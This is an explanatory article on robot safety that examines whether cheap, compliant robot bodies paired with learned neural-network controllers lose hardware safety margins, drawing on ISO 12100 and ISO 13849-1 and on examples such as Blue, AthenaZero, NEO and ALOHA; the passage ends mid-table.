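# Cheap robot bodies, learned controllers and the loss of hardware safety margins

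## How robots are kept from hurting people

Robot safety is the branch of machinery safety that deals with injuries robots can cause to people nearby. The standard case is an arm, a chain of links and motor-driven joints, working beside a person. Older factory robots mostly ran behind fences, but many newer ones share a bench or a room with people. Some builders now give these newer robots cheaper, less precise bodies and rely on a neural network to correct for the imprecision. The safety of a person beside such a robot depends partly on its body and partly on electronics and software that have to work when the person is in danger.

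### From a bad command to an injury

Suppose a robot arm sets metal housings on a workbench, where a worker fits the covers. The worker reaches across for a dropped screw just as the controller, the computer that determines how the arm moves, commands a fast move through the space where the worker's forearm is. A programmer may have typed a wrong coordinate, or a neural network may have misread the camera image. In either case, several things could still prevent the injury, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of the industrial-robot safety standard ISO 10218-1, has requirements for most of them.

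The controller's software can limit where the arm goes and how fast it moves, and reject any command outside those limits. In this case, a limit on space would help only if it kept the arm out of the area above the bench, which is impossible if the arm has to work there.

The command then reaches the drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. A separate safety controller can compare the arm's measured speed with a permitted maximum and trigger a protective stop when the arm exceeds it. An arm that moves at one metre per second and brakes evenly to rest in 0.3 seconds travels 15 centimetres while braking, plus the distance it covers before the safety controller reacts. ISO 10218-1 therefore also includes functions that limit stopping time and distance.

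Mechanical limits at a robot's motors and joints protect people regardless of what the robot is commanded to do. A small motor can produce only limited torque, a slipping clutch between the motor and the link caps the force, and a steel stop keeps a joint from moving past a set angle.

When a robot arm moves toward a worker's forearm, a laser scanner may detect the worker and slow or stop the arm. The worker may also pull back, or a colleague may hit the emergency stop. If the arm still hits the forearm, the severity of any injury depends on the mass, speed and shape of the part that strikes it, on any padding, and, if the arm pins the forearm to a bench, on how hard the motors keep pushing. The maker can keep that force low by designing the robot's body to limit it or by adding a control function that senses contact and stops the arm. Separate limits on force and speed define how much contact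 is acceptable.

A physical limit is one that the robot's body cannot exceed whatever command it receives. A small motor sets such a limit without relying on sensors or a safety controller. A monitored limit holds only while sensors and a safety controller detect a breach and stop the robot. If the limit depends on a scanner, for example, the lens must be clean, the processor must interpret the signal correctly and the switch must cut the power. Both kinds of limit can prevent the same injury, but a monitored limit often lets the robot do more useful work, since the arm can run fast and strong while nobody is near.

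### Design first, then safeguards, then instructions

ISO 12100 is the general standard for machine safety, and Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) adopts its 2010 edition unchanged. The standard defines risk as the combination of the severity and probability of harm, and it requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order.

Inherently safe design comes first. The designer removes or reduces hazards through features of the machine itself, such as gaps too narrow for a finger or wide enough for a whole arm, edges without burrs, and actuating forces too low to injure. The standard also lists limiting the mass and speed of moving parts, which together determine their kinetic energy (½mv²). Ten kilograms of moving parts carry 5 joules at 1 metre per second and 20 joules at 2 metres per second. Halving the mass at the higher speed reduces the energy to 10 joules.

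Where design cannot practicably reduce the risk enough, the designer adds safeguards such as fences, interlocked doors and light curtains, along with complementary equipment such as an emergency stop. The designer addresses the remaining risk in the information for users, which covers warnings, training, working practices and protective clothing. ISO 12100 expressly forbids using a manual as a substitute for design or safeguards.

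Safe design comes first because protection built into the machine will probably stay effective, whereas experience shows that "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated" and that people may not follow instructions. For example, a worker in a hurry can tape over a sensor but cannot easily make a light arm heavy. Design is also the only stage at which a hazard can be removed altogether.

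The order leaves room for judgement, because a designer may use safeguards when a design measure is not practicable. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, ranks the considerations that bear on such choices: the machine's safety over its whole life, then its ability to do its job, then ease of use, and last the cost of making, running and dismantling it. Under this ranking, cost is the weakest reason to leave out a protective feature. The 2010 edition remains in force until a revision passes. The draft failed a vote in late 2025 and a third draft followed in summer 2026, according to the consultancy page IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists 14 September 2026 as the end of the third draft's comment period.

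The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 moves its requirements for control systems from the chapter on inherently safe design to the chapter on safeguarding, which directly affects robots that depend on software. Because the 2010 edition covers control systems, including their limits on range, speed and acceleration, under inherently safe design, a reader could conclude that a speed cap in software belongs in the same category as a weak motor. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the fourth edition of the control-system standard ISO 13849-1, places protective control functions among the safeguards. That is the better place for them, since a speed cap in software can fail in the same ways as other safeguards.

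### Functional safety and its grades

When a robot relies on its control system to protect people, someone has to decide how reliable that system must be. This decision falls under functional safety, which Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) define in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* as the part of a machine's safety that depends on the machine and its controls working correctly. A circuit that stops the arm when it touches someone is part of functional safety, while foam on an arm link makes the robot safer without being part of it, because the foam doesn't depend on the controls.

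A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The protective stop is a safety function, but the routine that picks the next housing from a tray normally isn't, because if it fails, the housing stays in the tray. What counts is the consequence of failure, not the technology. If path-planning software is the only thing keeping an arm away from a worker, then keeping the arm away is a safety function, regardless of what the manufacturer calls it.

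ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. The designer first works out which level the risk requires. The German statutory accident insurers (DGUV) publish handbooks on the standard: *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) covers the previous edition, and a German handbook from 2025 covers the current one. In the 2025 handbook, the required level depends on three things: whether the injury would heal, as a bruise does, or be permanent or fatal; whether the person is in the danger zone often and for long, for instance more than once every fifteen minutes, or seldom and briefly; and whether the person could still get out of the way, perhaps because the machine moves slowly. A possible permanent injury, frequent exposure and no chance of escape lead to PL e. Exposure to the arm at the bench is plainly frequent, so the required level depends on how badly the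 arm can hurt someone and how fast it moves. A weaker or slower arm can therefore use safety functions with a lower PL.

The designer then estimates what level the actual circuit reaches, using its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when needed, so a fault that only stops the arm unnecessarily does not count. *PL (Performance Level)*, a page from the sensor maker Keyence, gives the PFH band for each level in the 2006 edition of the standard. The third column below converts the bands into years of uninterrupted running, and the last shows the safety integrity level (SIL), the corresponding grade in the standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061.

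| PL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Average time to one dangerous failure | SIL with the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | SIL 1 (upper part) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | SIL 1 (lower part) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | SIL 3 |

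Each SIL covers a tenfold range of PFH. IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, but DGUV notes that machinery has no known risks that would require it. For protection that acts at most once a year, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand instead of PFH. PFH is the relevant measure for robots near people because they need their stops far more often than that.

The PFH applies to the whole chain that carries out the function, and is calculated by adding the values of the links, according to *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, an entry in a Schneider Electric manual. If a scanner has a PFH of 1 × 10⁻⁷, a safety controller 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and a power cut-off in the drive 3 × 10⁻⁷, the sum is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the band of PL d. Most of that comes from the cut-off, so a better scanner would change little. A thousand such arms that each run 4,000 hours a year would have between one and two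 dangerous failures of this function a year. Most would injure nobody, because a person would also have to be in the way before anyone noticed the failure.

### What PFH counts and what it leaves out

The bands cover only random hardware failures, such as a relay contact welding shut, a capacitor drying out or a solder joint cracking. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but makers know from large numbers of parts how often such failures happen. According to DGUV, the PFH of a circuit depends on the quality of its components, the effectiveness of its self-tests and the fault tolerance of its structure. Two channels that check each other can reach a level that neither would reach alone, provided that no single event disables both.

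Systematic failures come from errors that were in the system from the start, such as an undersized brake, a flaw in the logic or a software mistake. Suppose an engineer sets a safety controller's speed limit at 2.5 metres per second when the risk assessment called for 0.25. Every robot with that setting is unsafe from its first day, even though no part has worn out or broken, and each will fail in the same way whenever the same situation arises. Duplicating the controller would not help, because the copy would have the same wrong limit. A lower PFH would not help either, because the calculation does not account for incorrect settings.

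Engineers therefore deal with systematic failures through the way they develop the system. They write down what the safety function must do, have other people review the design, restrict how programmers may write the code, and test the result against the specification. ISO 13849-1 scales these duties to the required performance level (PL). Its 2023 edition added a full clause on software and a requirement for a functional safety plan, which assigns tasks and responsibilities from the first specification through to later modifications. A claim of PL d thus combines a calculated failure rate with evidence that the developers worked with the care that PL d demands. Only the failure rate is quantified, and the use of the other evidence relies on the experience that disciplined development leaves fewer errors.

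A robot can behave dangerously even when every part works and meets its specification. A camera system may meet its specification and still fail to recognise a person crouching behind a box, because nobody thought of that case. Hess and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that extends safety work to hazards caused by insufficient functionality rather than by faults. The problem is worst in what they call open environments, where designers cannot list every situation in advance.

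### Programmed motion and learned policies

In conventional programming, a technician records positions or writes them as coordinates, and the controller computes a path between them. Another engineer can read the program and predict where the arm will go. A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into robot commands, and its behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. The policies with the widest range of tasks are mostly vision-language-action (VLA) models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes their inputs as camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the red block" and, in many systems, the joint positions. Their outputs are commands such as a velocity for the gripper, a torque for each joint or a small change of pose. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet. They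 then train it on demonstrations, often recorded while a person steered the robot by hand, so that it assigns a higher probability to the action the demonstrator took, given the instruction and the images so far. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Older systems divide the work into perception, planning and control, so an engineer can check, for example, where the perception module has placed a person before the robot moves. A VLA model goes from image to command within one network, which has no line of code telling the robot not to hit a worker.

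Many of these models also predict a short sequence of future actions from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother. If the worker reaches in during that sequence, the remaining commands may be based on an image taken before the hand arrived, unless the system takes a new image and replans.

A learned policy replaces only the part of a robot's control system that issues commands. Those commands still go to drives and motors, so a speed monitor, a scanner or a weak motor can limit the robot's motion in the same way whether a neural network or a program issued them. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 now lists artificial intelligence as a separate cause of hazardous machine behaviour, alongside faulty control logic, component failures and software errors, but the main item it lists under AI is behaviour that keeps changing on its own. A policy whose training ended before delivery does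 not change in that way and can still issue a bad command.

### The argument that cheap bodies cost protection

A safety layer is a measure able to prevent an injury by itself when the other measures have failed. The worry about cheap bodies and learned controllers is that robots of this kind have lost such layers. Stated in full, it has four premises:

1. Some physical properties limit harm whatever the controller commands.
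2. Learned controllers let builders leave those properties out.
3. A learned controller does not provide independent protection of known reliability.
4. No other layer makes up the loss.

If all four hold, these robots have fewer independent safety layers than the machines they replace.

The premise about physical properties applies the reasoning behind ISO 12100 to robots. It requires at least one property that limits force, speed or energy whatever the command, including a sustained push, but not every solid or expensive part has to be protective.

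A conventional program that sends an arm to fixed coordinates needs a body that ends up where the calculation puts it, which requires stiff links and precise gears that cost money. A learned policy that uses a camera to track the gripper and correct its motion may work with looser gears and links that bend. The argument that these cheaper bodies lose safety margins holds only if the parts the builder saves on also protected people. Advocates of light, compliant robots argue the opposite, that stiffness and heavy gearing make an arm dangerous to touch and learned control finally allows builders to do without them.

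The premise about the learned controller contains two separate conditions, independence and known reliability. Protection is independent, roughly, if the event that makes it necessary does not also disable it. A policy that moves through a forearm because it failed to detect it can hardly also protect against that failure. Known reliability means having a defensible figure or grade, such as PL d, and even a policy that avoids people very well might lack one. Hess and colleagues give reasons to expect difficulty in establishing one: training data, rather than a written specification, determines much of the controller's behavior, rare dangerous cases are costly to collect, and engineers struggle to interpret the network's decisions.

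Whether another safeguard makes up for the loss of hardware safety margins depends on the robot and where it works. A fence, a scanner with its own safety controller or a low speed limit could each be enough, and a builder may spend the money saved on a cheaper body on these. The premise that no other layer makes up for the loss therefore holds only for robots without an adequate substitute.

Even a sound argument about a robot's layers of protection doesn't establish how many people it will injure. Hess and colleagues estimate how often severe harm occurs by multiplying four quantities: the rate of hazardous behaviour, the probability that such behaviour leads to a critical event, the probability that nothing brings the event under control, and the probability that severe harm follows. A better controller lowers the rate of hazardous behaviour. Scanners and protective stops lower the probability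 that a critical event goes uncontrolled. A lighter or weaker body mostly reduces the severity of the result.

In an invented example, the arm at the bench makes a dangerous move once in 1,000 hours, a person is in the way one time in ten, the safeguards fail to stop the arm once in 1,000 such cases, and one contact in ten causes a severe injury. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour. If the body caused a severe injury at every contact, the safeguards could fail only once in 10,000 cases for the rate to stay the same. If the body were so light that only one contact in a hundred was severe, they could fail once in 100 cases. The failure rate used for the safeguards must be the rate when the arm has already made a dangerous move. If the fault that causes the move also disables the scanner, the safeguards will fail far more often than once in 1,000 cases.

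## Which properties of a robot's body protect people

A cheaper robot body protects people less only if it lacks physical properties that limit harm whatever the controller commands. Most of the qualities that make a robot expensive have other purposes. Repeatability (how closely an arm returns to the same point each time) and stiffness (how little it bends under load) help the robot do its task. Long-lived gears, good cooling and sound wiring keep it working. The qualities that limit harm include a low moving mass, weak motors, hard stops, slip clutches, brakes that close when the power fails, and duplicate encoders (second angle sensors that check the first).

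### The worst-command test

A limit on what a robot can do is physical only if it holds under the worst possible command from the controller, such as full current to every motor for as long as does the most damage. This is true even though a policy may never issue such a command in practice.

| Quality | Purpose | Effect under the worst command |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Task | None |
| Stiffness | Task | None on a sustained push, though a flexible arm softens the first contact |
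| Gear life, cooling, wiring | Keeping the machine working | Almost none while the parts are sound |
| Low moving mass | Limiting harm | Less energy at any given speed |
| Weak motors | Limiting harm | Less pushing force and slower acceleration |
| Slip clutch | Limiting harm | A cap on the force that reaches the link |
| Hard stop | Limiting harm | A cap on how far the joint turns |
| Brake that closes on power loss | Limiting harm | None until something cuts the power |
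| Duplicate encoder | Limiting harm | None until a safety controller compares the readings and stops the arm |

The brake and the duplicate encoder cannot by themselves stop the robot from carrying out a bad command. The brake stays open while the motors have power, and the second encoder only measures the dangerous motion more reliably. Both are there to support monitored limits, which may be useless without them.

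A motor that overheats has to stop, but it heats up far too slowly for this to protect people. Gealy, McKinley and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* that their arm can hold a 2-kilogram load at full stretch for about two minutes before its shoulder motors warm by more than 10 °C. A hand trapped under the arm would be injured long before that.

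### Why gears make an arm heavy to the touch

Electric motors turn fast and produce little torque, so most robot joints have a gearbox. A gearbox with a ratio of N to 1 divides the speed by N and multiplies the torque by N. A person who pushes the arm has to spin the rotor, the turning part of the motor, N times as fast as the joint, and the gearbox also multiplies the rotor's resistance by N. The person therefore feels the rotor's inertia multiplied by N², which engineers call reflected inertia.

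A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² adds 0.0001 × 100² = 1 kg m² at the joint through a 100:1 gearbox, but only 0.01 kg m² through a 10:1 gearbox. A force F applied at a distance r from a joint with inertia J produces a torque Fr and an angular acceleration of Fr/J, so the point of contact accelerates at Fr²/J. Dividing force by acceleration gives the effective mass at that point, J/r². Half a metre from the joint, the rotor therefore feels like 4 kg through the 100:1 gearbox and 0.04 kg through the 10:1 gearbox.

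Both the arm's links and its motors' rotors contribute to the mass a person would feel at a given point on the robot. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this the effective mass in *AthenaZero*, and calculate that the rotors more than double it in highly geared arms.

A low gear ratio has a price, however. Suppose that the same motor can produce 1 newton-metre and turn at up to 300 radians per second, that the link adds 1 kilogram at the half-metre point, and that the arm has room to swing through 2 radians (about 115 degrees) before it hits anyone. Leaving out friction and gravity, the worst command then gives these results:

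| | 100:1 gearbox | 10:1 gearbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained push at 0.5 m | 200 N | 20 N |
| Speed reached at 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| Kinetic energy at that speed | 5.6 J | 20 J |

At 1.5 metres per second, the arm with the lower gear ratio has about 1.2 joules of kinetic energy, a fifth as much as the other arm. But it can also move much faster, because the other arm's gearbox limits the joint to a hundredth of the motor's speed. A low gear ratio therefore protects someone the arm pins against a bench or bumps at moderate speed, but not someone it hits at the end of a full-power swing.

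A designer who lowers the gear ratio usually fits a larger motor to recover the torque, and a larger rotor has more inertia. Morgan and colleagues point out that, under idealised scaling laws, the two effects cancel for a given output torque and motor mass. The benefit of a lower ratio comes from reducing the gearing, which adds mass, inertia and friction of its own. A high ratio also doesn't always mean high reflected inertia. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) lists a tiny motor with an 88:1 gearbox whose reflected inertia works out at 0.00013 kg m², compared with 0.00017 kg m² for a larger motor with no gears.

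### The case that cheap, compliant bodies are safer

Advocates of cheap bodies say that the stiff, highly geared industrial arm is the dangerous one. Collaborative robots, which are arms sold for work beside people, often have the same construction. Morgan and colleagues write that these robots get their safety from programmed safeguards rather than from low inertia, and that they have to run far below their top speeds when contact is likely. If so, these arms already relied mostly on monitored limits to protect people from a hard impact, and replacing them with cheaper robots would not remove a physical limit.

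The Berkeley arm "Blue", built by Gealy and colleagues, is an early and complete version of this case. They observed that high repeatability may matter less under learned control, and that robots often collide with things while learning. They therefore gave up precision for compliance, so the arm moves when something pushes it. An outside force can turn Blue's motors backwards through the transmission, a property called backdrivability, so its compliance doesn't depend on sensors measuring the push and a controller responding, as it does in some arms. Blue uses toothed belts with a ratio of 7.125:1 instead of the usual gearboxes.

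Blue's rotors have five times the inertia of the rotor in the example above, yet each adds only about 0.025 kg m² at the joint, the same as a 0.1-kilogram mass half a metre away. The arm weighs 8.7 kilograms, carries 2 kilograms continuously and returns to a position to within 3.7 millimetres. Gealy and colleagues estimated a price below $5,000 in volume production, when the Franka Emika arm cost $29,900 and a KUKA LBR more than $67,000. *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff, in which the robot's builders accepted some play in cheap planetary gears because learned policies with tight feedback had done delicate work on imprecise hardware.

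The best measurement in favour of such drives comes from AthenaZero, a two-armed research robot with gear ratios of about 5:1 to 10:1. Morgan and colleagues swung a 1-kilogram pendulum into the side of its wrist and into the wrist of a Franka Research 3, a common collaborative arm, five times each. They calculated each arm's effective mass by dividing the impulse of the blow by the change in the arm's speed, which gave 0.83 kilograms for AthenaZero and 3.3 for the Franka. The peak force was 124 newtons for AthenaZero and 208 for the Franka. The pendulum bounced back off the Franka but kept moving forward after hitting AthenaZero, which gave way.

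Software cannot fully imitate this. A controller that measures joint torque can make a motor seem lighter, typically by a factor of four to six, but only after contact has produced a force to measure, so the initial impact depends on the real inertia. The advocates are clearly right about this, and their argument supports the premise that some bodies protect people in a way that no controller can.

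Makers of home robots now take the same view. 1X's *NEO*, the specification for a humanoid with US deliveries planned from 2026, lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms), a soft polymer body, covered joints and "low inertia tendon drives", in which motors pull on cords. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026) gives transmission ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the hand, against the 100:1 and 200:1 it calls common elsewhere, and describes fingers that yield when someone slaps them or a drawer closes on them. Although NEO runs on a learned general-purpose model, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Frick in *Tendons, Not Gears* that safe contact is "a hardware problem" and not "an AI problem".

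Robots Around The House's forum post *Neo's unique gearless design* quotes 1X as saying that 80:1 gearing can make a humanoid's leg move as if it had a 24-kilogram weight on the foot, and that its own design cuts this to 0.5 kilograms. These are the company's own figures, and they imply a 48-fold reduction. Removing an 80:1 gearbox from an unchanged motor would cut the reflected inertia 6,400-fold, but a larger motor and the leg's own mass could easily account for the smaller reduction.

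### Light arms at full power

The pendulum test measured what happens when something hits a robot that is holding still, so it doesn't show what the robot could do if it were given the worst possible command. AthenaZero is capable of forceful, fast movement. Its shoulder joints produce up to 90 newton-metres, and it threw a tennis ball at 30.8 metres per second.

Speed quickly offsets the advantage of low mass, as a rough comparison shows. *Design of a low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a top speed of 1.7 metres per second for the Franka Panda, an earlier model of the Franka arm. At that speed, an effective mass of 3.3 kilograms has 4.8 joules of kinetic energy. AthenaZero's effective mass of 0.83 kilograms has the same energy at 3.4 metres per second, and 27 joules at 8 metres per second, the hand speed that 1X lists for NEO. The comparison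 somewhat favours the Franka, because its speed limit is partly a safety setting that a worst-case command might override.

NEO's specification also gives a head injury criterion below 250. This measure comes from car crash testing and combines how sharply and for how long a blow accelerates the head. It rises steeply with impact speed, which the specification doesn't include, so the figure doesn't show what a hand moving at 8 metres per second would do. The robot can lift 154 pounds (70 kilograms), which takes almost 700 newtons, and 1X gives fingertip forces of up to 45 newtons. The fingers yield to a blow from outside, so the company's description of the hands as "gentle by construction" is fair in that respect, but they can squeeze hard under full current.

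Kim and colleagues built a cheaper example, a two-armed robot called ARMADA. Each arm costs $3,040 in parts and has only 1.09 kilograms of moving mass, compared with 18 kilograms for the Franka Panda. The team wanted inertia low enough for the arm to be safe even at its top speed of 6.16 metres per second. They used the robot to snatch objects, throw them and swing a hammer. These demonstrations show that the arm is fast and withstands impacts, but not how badly it would hurt someone.

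Low mass also protects people less when the robot is holding something, such as the hammer. Gealy and colleagues give Blue's greatest inertia about the shoulder as 0.75 kg m² without a load and 2 kg m² with one. Blue's supply voltage does limit how fast its joints can turn. The motors turn at 6.8 revolutions per minute for each volt, so with a 48-volt supply and the reduction through the belts, a joint can reach only about 46 revolutions per minute, or 3.4 metres per second at the end of the outstretched arm. One joint turning at that rate carries about 9 joules without a load and 23 with one. No command to the motors can raise the supply voltage, though several joints moving together could move the hand faster than 3.4 metres per second.

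Some methods reduce an arm's effective mass in a collision without changing its parts. An arm with more joints than it needs can reach the same point in several postures, some of which have less effective mass in the direction of a likely collision. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recommends choosing those postures so that the robot can safely move faster. But the controller chooses the posture, so its worst possible command includes the posture with the most effective mass. The review also explains that designing for a trapped body part is conservative because the trapped tissue absorbs nearly all of the collision energy, while a person's free arm or hand moves away and takes some of the energy with it.

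### Cheap bodies that are strong or heavy

A cheap robot can still be strong enough to hurt someone. Unitree sells its G1 humanoid from $13,500 before tax and shipping, and warns buyers that the robot is extremely powerful and that they should keep a safe distance. The G1 is about 132 centimetres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and has a maximum joint torque of 120 newton-metres, according to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*. At 0.4 metres from the joint, that torque produces a force of 300 newtons. The robot's controllers are trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and its body fails the worst-command test by Unitree's own account. The G1 can also fall on someone, and light limbs do little to prevent that.

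A lawsuit makes a similar allegation about Figure AI, a more prominent company that makes humanoids. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued for wrongful termination after warning executives that the company's robots could fracture a human skull. According to Futurism, the suit says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. These are one side's claims, but if they are true, the danger came from the robot's strength, regardless of its price.

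The cheapest arms are usually not compliant either. Kosanovic and Chagas Vaz (2026) note in *TinyARM-X* that most inexpensive arms use compact servos that hold their position rigidly, which complicates safety. Their own arm costs less than $350 and yields to a push of 1.4 newtons. With a payload of 33.5 grams and a top speed of 0.77 metres per second, it could hardly hurt anyone even on the worst command, unless it was holding something sharp. But this protection comes from being too small and weak for most work, so a robot that has to lift a full saucepan cannot rely on it.

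Sprout, a humanoid for developers, falls in between, with some protection from its body and some from software. *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics Team, 2026) describes a robot 1.07 metres tall that weighs 22.7 kilograms, with soft panels and with motors and gears sized for each joint rather than oversized. No command can change those features, but software sets the 12-newton limit on its fingertip grip, so that limit can change. Much of Sprout's compliance also comes from training, which rewards its policies for resisting outside forces as little as possible. This training may work well in everyday use, but it does not protect people from the policies' own errors.

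### Which savings remove protection

Looser repeatability and more flexible links reduce protection only slightly, unless another safeguard relies on knowing where the arm is. When Gealy and colleagues commanded a sudden 6-degree turn of Blue's shoulder with a 2-kilogram load, the gripper overshot by 2.8 centimetres. A designer who wants the arm to stop short of a person has to add this overshoot to the stopping distance, which is easy if someone has measured it.

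Lowering a robot's gear ratio usually makes contact with a person safer, but it also makes brakes more important. Friction in a 100:1 gearbox helps hold an arm up when the power fails, while an easily backdriven arm sinks if the builder has also saved money by leaving out the brake. ARMADA's bare arm would do little harm by sinking, but the same arm could do a great deal if it were holding a pan of hot oil.

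Savings on sensors are harder to notice. Blue measures each joint with a single encoder on the motor, and Gealy and colleagues list skipping belts among the problems still to solve. If the belt skips one tooth on the 114-tooth pulley, the pulley ends up about 3 degrees from its measured position, and the gripper may be a few centimetres off. A safety controller that reads the same encoder would have the same error. Gealy and colleagues suggest encoders on the output side to improve repeatability, and these would also reveal the skipped tooth. ARMADA and AthenaZero also omit torque sensors and infer torque from motor current. Kim and colleagues had to calibrate this conversion themselves with an electronic scale because the vendor's data was inaccurate. The inferred torque may be accurate enough for moving the arm, but a contact-triggered stop then has no separate measurement of force.

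Designers may remove hard stops for reasons unrelated to safety. Gealy and colleagues planned to add slip rings, rotating electrical contacts that let a joint turn endlessly, partly to reduce cable wear and partly to eliminate hard stops. The change would make the arm more capable and durable, but it would also remove a physical limit on where it can go.

Using cheaper wear parts can shorten the life of a protective part, though it doesn't change what a robot in good condition can do. A worn brake may slip, and Kim and colleagues note that tendons may loosen after hard impacts and need frequent adjustment.

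Sometimes a cheaper part adds protection. Morgan and colleagues used off-the-shelf motor drivers in AthenaZero that supply at most 70 amperes, although the motors can take 130 in short bursts. These drivers keep the robot's torque well below what its motors could deliver, but replacing them with better ones would remove that limit without any change to the arm itself.

Some physical properties therefore limit harm whatever the controller commands, but precision is not one of them. Two of the most useful, small motors and light links, tend to make a robot cheaper. The protective parts that a builder can omit to save money are mainly clutches, brakes and second encoders. Of these, only the clutch physically limits harm on its own. How much protection is lost by omitting brakes or second encoders depends on whether the robot has a safety controller that would have used them.

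## How learned controllers make up for imprecise hardware

Sergey Levine, a robotics professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues that better AI lets builders use cheaper robot bodies. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that the PR2 research robot he worked with in 2014 cost $400,000. He said the arms he bought when he started his Berkeley lab cost $30,000 each, and the arms at Physical Intelligence now cost about $3,000 each. The PR2 price included two arms and a wheeled base, so the tenfold drop in the price of an arm is the fairer comparison.

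Levine attributed the drop to larger production runs, better ways of building motorised machines, and smarter software. He argued that a factory robot needs more precision and robustness than a robot with "cheap visual feedback" because it has to repeat its motions closely. He did not estimate how much of the saving came from software. He still named reliability and cost as his main hardware concerns, largely because both affect how much training data he can collect.

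Whether this saving costs any protection depends on which properties of the body a learned controller can replace.

### Correcting errors by sight

Suppose a joint has one degree of play, so the link can turn by one degree while the motor stands still. A gripper 0.6 metres from the joint can then be off by 0.6 × sin 1° = 0.0105 metres, or about 10 millimetres. An encoder on the motor can't detect this error because it measures only the motor's position. A conventional program that moves the motor to the calculated angle can therefore close the gripper about 10 millimetres away from the screw it was meant to pick up.

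A policy's camera image shows the gripper to the left of the screw. In its training data, similar images were paired with commands to move right, so the policy sets a target a little further to the right. The motor turns, takes up the play and then moves the link. The next image shows a smaller error, and the policy corrects again. If each correction removes 60 percent of the remaining error, the error falls from 10.5 millimetres to 4.2, then 1.7, then 0.7. At ten corrections a second, this takes 0.3 seconds. The policy does not have to measure the play or identify which joint has it.

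The image's resolution limits how fine the correction can be. If an image 640 pixels wide covers 60 centimetres of bench, each pixel covers about a millimetre. Finer work needs a camera closer to the gripper, such as one on the robot's wrist. The camera must also have a clear view of both the gripper and the screw.

The controller cannot correct a movement until the camera image has arrived and the policy has processed it. If 0.1 seconds pass between the exposure and the first corrected movement, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres. That delay hardly matters when the arm is reaching for a screw lying on a bench, but if a hand appears 5 centimetres in front of the gripper, the gripper hits it before any correction starts.

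Feedback also cannot supply torque that the motor lacks. If lifting a housing takes 12 newton-metres and the motor produces at most 10, the housing stays on the bench however much torque the policy commands. Builders of robots that lift heavy things must therefore still buy strong motors.

### Preparing a policy for an imperfect body

Many developers train policies in simulation, where gears have no play and motors deliver exactly the torque the policy commands. A policy that relies on this may fail on a real robot. One remedy, domain randomisation, is to vary the simulated body. Before each practice run, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, friction and motor strength. The elbow motor may have 90 percent of its nominal strength in one run and 108 percent in the next. The developers look for the policy π that maximises

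E[R(π, ψ)], with ψ drawn from P,

where ψ is one set of body properties, P is the range from which the simulator draws them, and R is the total reward that the policy earns with that body. A policy that works only for one exact motor strength has a low average, so training favours policies that tolerate the whole range. This prepares the policy for a real robot only if the range includes something close to it. If the simulator has no gear play at all, varying the friction may not help with gear play.

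Developers can also make the simulated motors more like the real ones. They move a real joint, record the commands and the resulting motion, and fit a model, which may be a neural network, to predict the motion from the commands. The policy then practises on a simulated joint that lags, sticks and overshoots much as the real one does. This is particularly useful for cheap motors because their data sheets may be wrong, as the builders of the low-cost arm ARMADA found.

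A policy can also adapt while it runs by inferring the body's condition from recent motion. If a command that usually turns the elbow by 2 degrees has just turned it by 1.2, the elbow is either weak or carrying a heavy load, and the policy can command a larger movement or use other joints. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) makes this inference explicit with an estimator called HealthNet. HealthNet uses the current observation and the last ten observations and commands to score each joint from 0 for a dead motor to 1 for a healthy one. The policy receives these scores along with its other inputs. During training, the simulator multiplies each command by the joint's true health, so the true values are available to correct the estimator. On a real robot they are unknown, and the policy has only the estimates.

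### ALOHA, an early test on cheap arms

In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) asked whether learning could make up for imprecise arms in delicate work. They built ALOHA, a system that cost less than $20,000 in total, including two working arms at about $5,600 each. A person steers these arms by moving two smaller arms by hand. The working arms are accurate to within 5 to 8 millimetres of a calculated position and have a repeatability of 1 millimetre.

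The team recorded 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks and 100 for a sixth, or 10 to 20 minutes of data per task. They trained a separate policy for each task, using joint positions and images from four webcams as inputs, and ran each policy 25 times.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
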